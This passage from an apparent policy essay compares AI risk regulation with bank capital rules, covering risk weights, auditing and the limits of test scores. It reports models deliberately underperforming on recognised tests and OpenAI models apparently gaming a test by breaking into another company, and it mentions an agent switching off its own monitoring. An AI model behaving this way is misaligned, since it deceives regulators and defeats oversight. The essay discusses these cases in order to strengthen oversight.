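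The developer could also make a real change by giving trained reviewers enough time to examine each action and the authority to refuse it. The required fund would again fall to $6.2 billion, but this time the reduction would be justified. To tell the two cases apart, the regulator would need information such as how long reviewers spend on each decision and how often they refuse an action.

The largest banks can lower their capital surcharge by shrinking certain activities just before the end of the year, when regulators measure them. The Federal Reserve has therefore proposed using averages of daily or monthly values for some of these measurements. An AI developer could lower a one-day measurement even more easily, by switching off its riskiest agents for that day.

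### Default records and test scores

Researchers could prove that banks' default estimates were wrong by comparing them with actual defaults. In 2008 the German data contained 51,332 loans with model-based risk weights, and more than 1,000 of them defaulted within a year.

AI has no comparable record of severe accidents. Suppose five leading developers each have a 1 per cent chance of one every year. The chance that none of them has an accident in ten years is

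$$0.99^{50} \approx 61\%.$$

Ten years without an incident would therefore be normal, and would also be normal if the true chance were a tenth as large. By the usual statistical standard, those ten years would rule out only a yearly chance above about 6 per cent, and by then the models would be very different from those at the start.

This makes the weights hard to defend. If the correct weight for the most dangerous class in the example were 30 instead of 3, the required fund would be $34.2 billion instead of $7.2 billion. A bank regulator can compare a weight with years of losses, but an AI regulator would have to rely mostly on expert opinion, minor incidents and test scores.

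*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's score on a capability test is an input to a risk estimate, not a measure of risk. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, whether its safeguards hold and what the attacker does next.

Models may also behave differently in tests. Mehta cites experiments from 2024 in which models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models gamed a test in a different way, by attacking another company, apparently to find the answers. A borrower may tidy up its accounts before applying for a loan, but the bank eventually learns whether it repays. A regulator who lowers a model's weight because of a good safety score may not learn that the score was misleading until something goes badly wrong.

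### Risk models and outside auditors

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, want developers to model risk explicitly. Developers would describe each route from a dangerous capability to harm and estimate the probability and damage at each step. Independent experts would audit the work, and regulators would compare the result with a limit set in advance.

Suppose 20 criminal groups a year try to use a model for a major cyberattack. Each has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards, and those that do have a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected number of attacks is

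$$20 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.1$$

a year, or one every ten years. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the answer could be anything from one attack in 270 years to almost three a year. That range is too wide to set a precise weight. But the exercise does show which assumption matters, and an auditor can challenge a 5 per cent failure rate more easily than a single overall score.

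The steps may also depend on one another. If one group finds a way past the safeguards and publishes it, all 20 can use it. Touzet and colleagues note that existing work on AI risk tends to overlook such connections.

Lawmakers have started with rules on AI audits and auditors. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Risk weights, which neither measure sets, would need a supply of auditors whom developers can't easily influence.

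Another California bill, SB 813, took a riskier approach in its original 2025 form. The attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning each company its auditor and paying the auditors from a common levy.

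Regulators could also borrow Plosser and Santos's method and have several auditors score the same model separately. An auditor who always scored lower than the others would stand out. Plosser and Santos warn that assessors who expect such comparisons may report what they think others will. Auditors therefore shouldn't see one another's scores, and the regulator should sometimes include a model whose faults it already knows.

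Behn and colleagues doubt that better supervision would make complicated risk weights work, because banks adapt to whatever rule is in place. The case for simple weights is stronger in AI because there is so little accident data. A regulator could begin with three or four broad classes, defined mainly by what a system has permission to do, and let developers move a system to a lower class only after an outside inspection. This would give some harmless systems too high a weight. Touzet and colleagues also found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, combine estimates of probability with firm requirements for the worst events. An AI regulator could likewise forbid a few things outright, such as letting an agent switch off its own monitoring, however low the estimated risk.
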